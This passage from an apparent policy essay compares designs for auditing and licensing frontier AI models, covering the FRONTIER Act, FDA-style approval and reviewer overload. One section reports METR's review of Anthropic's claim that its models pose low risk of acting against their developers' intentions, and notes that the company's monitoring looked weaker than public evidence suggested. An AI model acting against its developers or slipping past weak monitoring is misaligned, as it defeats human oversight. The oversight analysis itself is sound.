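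Khan doubts that private auditors are necessary. Governments license private assessors when they have too many products to check themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Few qualified auditors exist, so somebody would have to build the profession almost from scratch. She thinks government assessors could start sooner and would be easier to keep independent, though she accepts that a mix of the two might make sense if the number of models grew. Her argument is persuasive for the first few years, provided Congress pays salaries high enough to recruit assessors.

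A small market would also make auditors hard to discipline. If three IVOs shared five developers equally and the government withdrew one IVO's licence, the other two would each have 50% more work. Officials would hesitate to punish a careless auditor if that meant some of the largest developers would not be audited on time.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion article in an accounting magazine, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward. He adds that oversight will begin too late unless verification is truly independent and companies record events as they happen. Such records would save an overloaded auditor the time of reconstructing months of decisions from interviews.

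The Secretary could use the emergency power without waiting for an audit to finish, so overloaded IVOs would not block it. But the Secretary would have to hear about the danger and have someone competent to judge it. When the Commerce Department acted on Amazon's report in June, there was no public sign that anyone had asked CAISI to check the report first.

OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act in September, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. In June, the company had opposed letting CAISI block releases, but an annual audit and a rarely used emergency power would constrain a developer much less than a licence for every model.

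The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, which would still need the president's signature. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her principles in October, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights the federal role she wants in testing. The next bill may therefore rely less on private auditors.

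### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

METR, a small nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already done much of what these proposals would require of an outside evaluator. In October 2026 it published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions.

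METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm rather than because of their safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

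In November METR used Anthropic's internal data to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to help from AI. It also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research, though it said it based this on what it expected from future models. METR's estimate may have prompted the announcement, but the timing is the only evidence.

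These reviews show that an evaluator can publicly disagree with a company that controls its access. METR had the expertise to question Anthropic's reasoning and was free to publish its conclusions, but it had no legal right to the data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their research. Outsiders therefore cannot properly check the estimate. Another developer could refuse METR access, and METR has some reason to stay on good terms with developers that grant it.

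The October review also shows a weakness in cabined discretion. METR was qualified, apparently had enough access and agreed that the risk was probably low, so none of the four violations Anthropic lists would have occurred. An agency bound by the restriction therefore could not have acted, even though METR considered the evidence far from adequate. An FDA reviewer who thought the same of a company's evidence would refuse to approve the drug.

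### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

Approval regulation would put the burden of proof on the developer. Supporters of mandatory vetting include the centre-left think tank Third Way. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives a more cautious analysis. Daniel Carpenter also led the studies of drug deadlines and helped write the strict definition of regulatory capture.

In Carpenter and Ezell's definition, the company must also run a minimum set of experiments, and the government bases its decision partly or wholly on the results. They identify several ways in which frontier AI fits this system poorly:

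- The product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed compound, while a developer can update a model, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards after release.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms. A clinical trial measures side effects in patients, but there is no comparable trial for a loss of control.
- The harm may spread well beyond the people who use the product.
- Several companies may share responsibility, if one trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells the result.

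Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that licensing is impossible. They expect better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to solve some of these problems.

The difficulty of defining the product matters most when the reviewer is overloaded, because someone must decide whether each update needs a new review. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for repeating an evaluation. Anthropic would require new documents when a model is materially more capable than earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. The developer would usually be the first to judge whether an update needed a new review. Boeing had a similar advantage when the FAA reviewed the 737 MAX as a version of an existing aircraft. A reviewer with little time would be tempted to accept the developer's judgment.

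Some critics expect licensing to serve the companies that ask for it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. Stigler's theory supports this suspicion, but a company's backing for a rule does not by itself meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. Anthropic's framework would exempt most start-ups, because they neither earn $500 million from AI nor spend $1 billion on research. Khan points out that such requirements still act as a tollbooth for a start-up when it reaches the frontier.

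Others expect regulators to be obstructive. The Cato Institute opposes licensing AI in principle, and Amodei worries that the FDA will hold back useful drugs. The same agency could defer to large developers and obstruct newcomers, because large developers could afford staff to answer every question and would soon know the reviewers, while newcomers would wait in the same queue without that help.

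### What an overloaded reviewer would do under each design

The table assumes that reviewers can finish only about half their work on time. The last column is a prediction, least certain for Amodei's November plan, which is still an outline. For comparison, the final row describes a licence like the FDA's.

| Design | Default if the review is late | Power to block | Who pays the evaluator | Likely result under overload |
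|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer may release the model | None | Taxpayers fund CAISI; developers pay for a separate annual audit | Developers release some models without a finished evaluation |
| Anthropic's framework with cabined discretion | The model stays in use unless the agency acts | Yes, but only for the four violations | The developer, unless lawmakers choose pooled or public funding | The agency misses poor evaluations and brings few cases |
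| Amodei's November plan | The wait before a model helps build its successor ends after perhaps 60 to 90 days | Yes, for releases and training runs | The government, or whoever funds the licensed testers | A short delay, then permission unless officials intervene |
| FRONTIER Act | The model stays in use unless the Secretary acts | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary | The developer | Hurried or late audits, with occasional abrupt orders |
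| Approval on the model of the FDA | The developer must wait | Yes, by withholding approval | Taxpayers and developers, through fees set under a statute | A queue at first, then pressure to hurry reviews |
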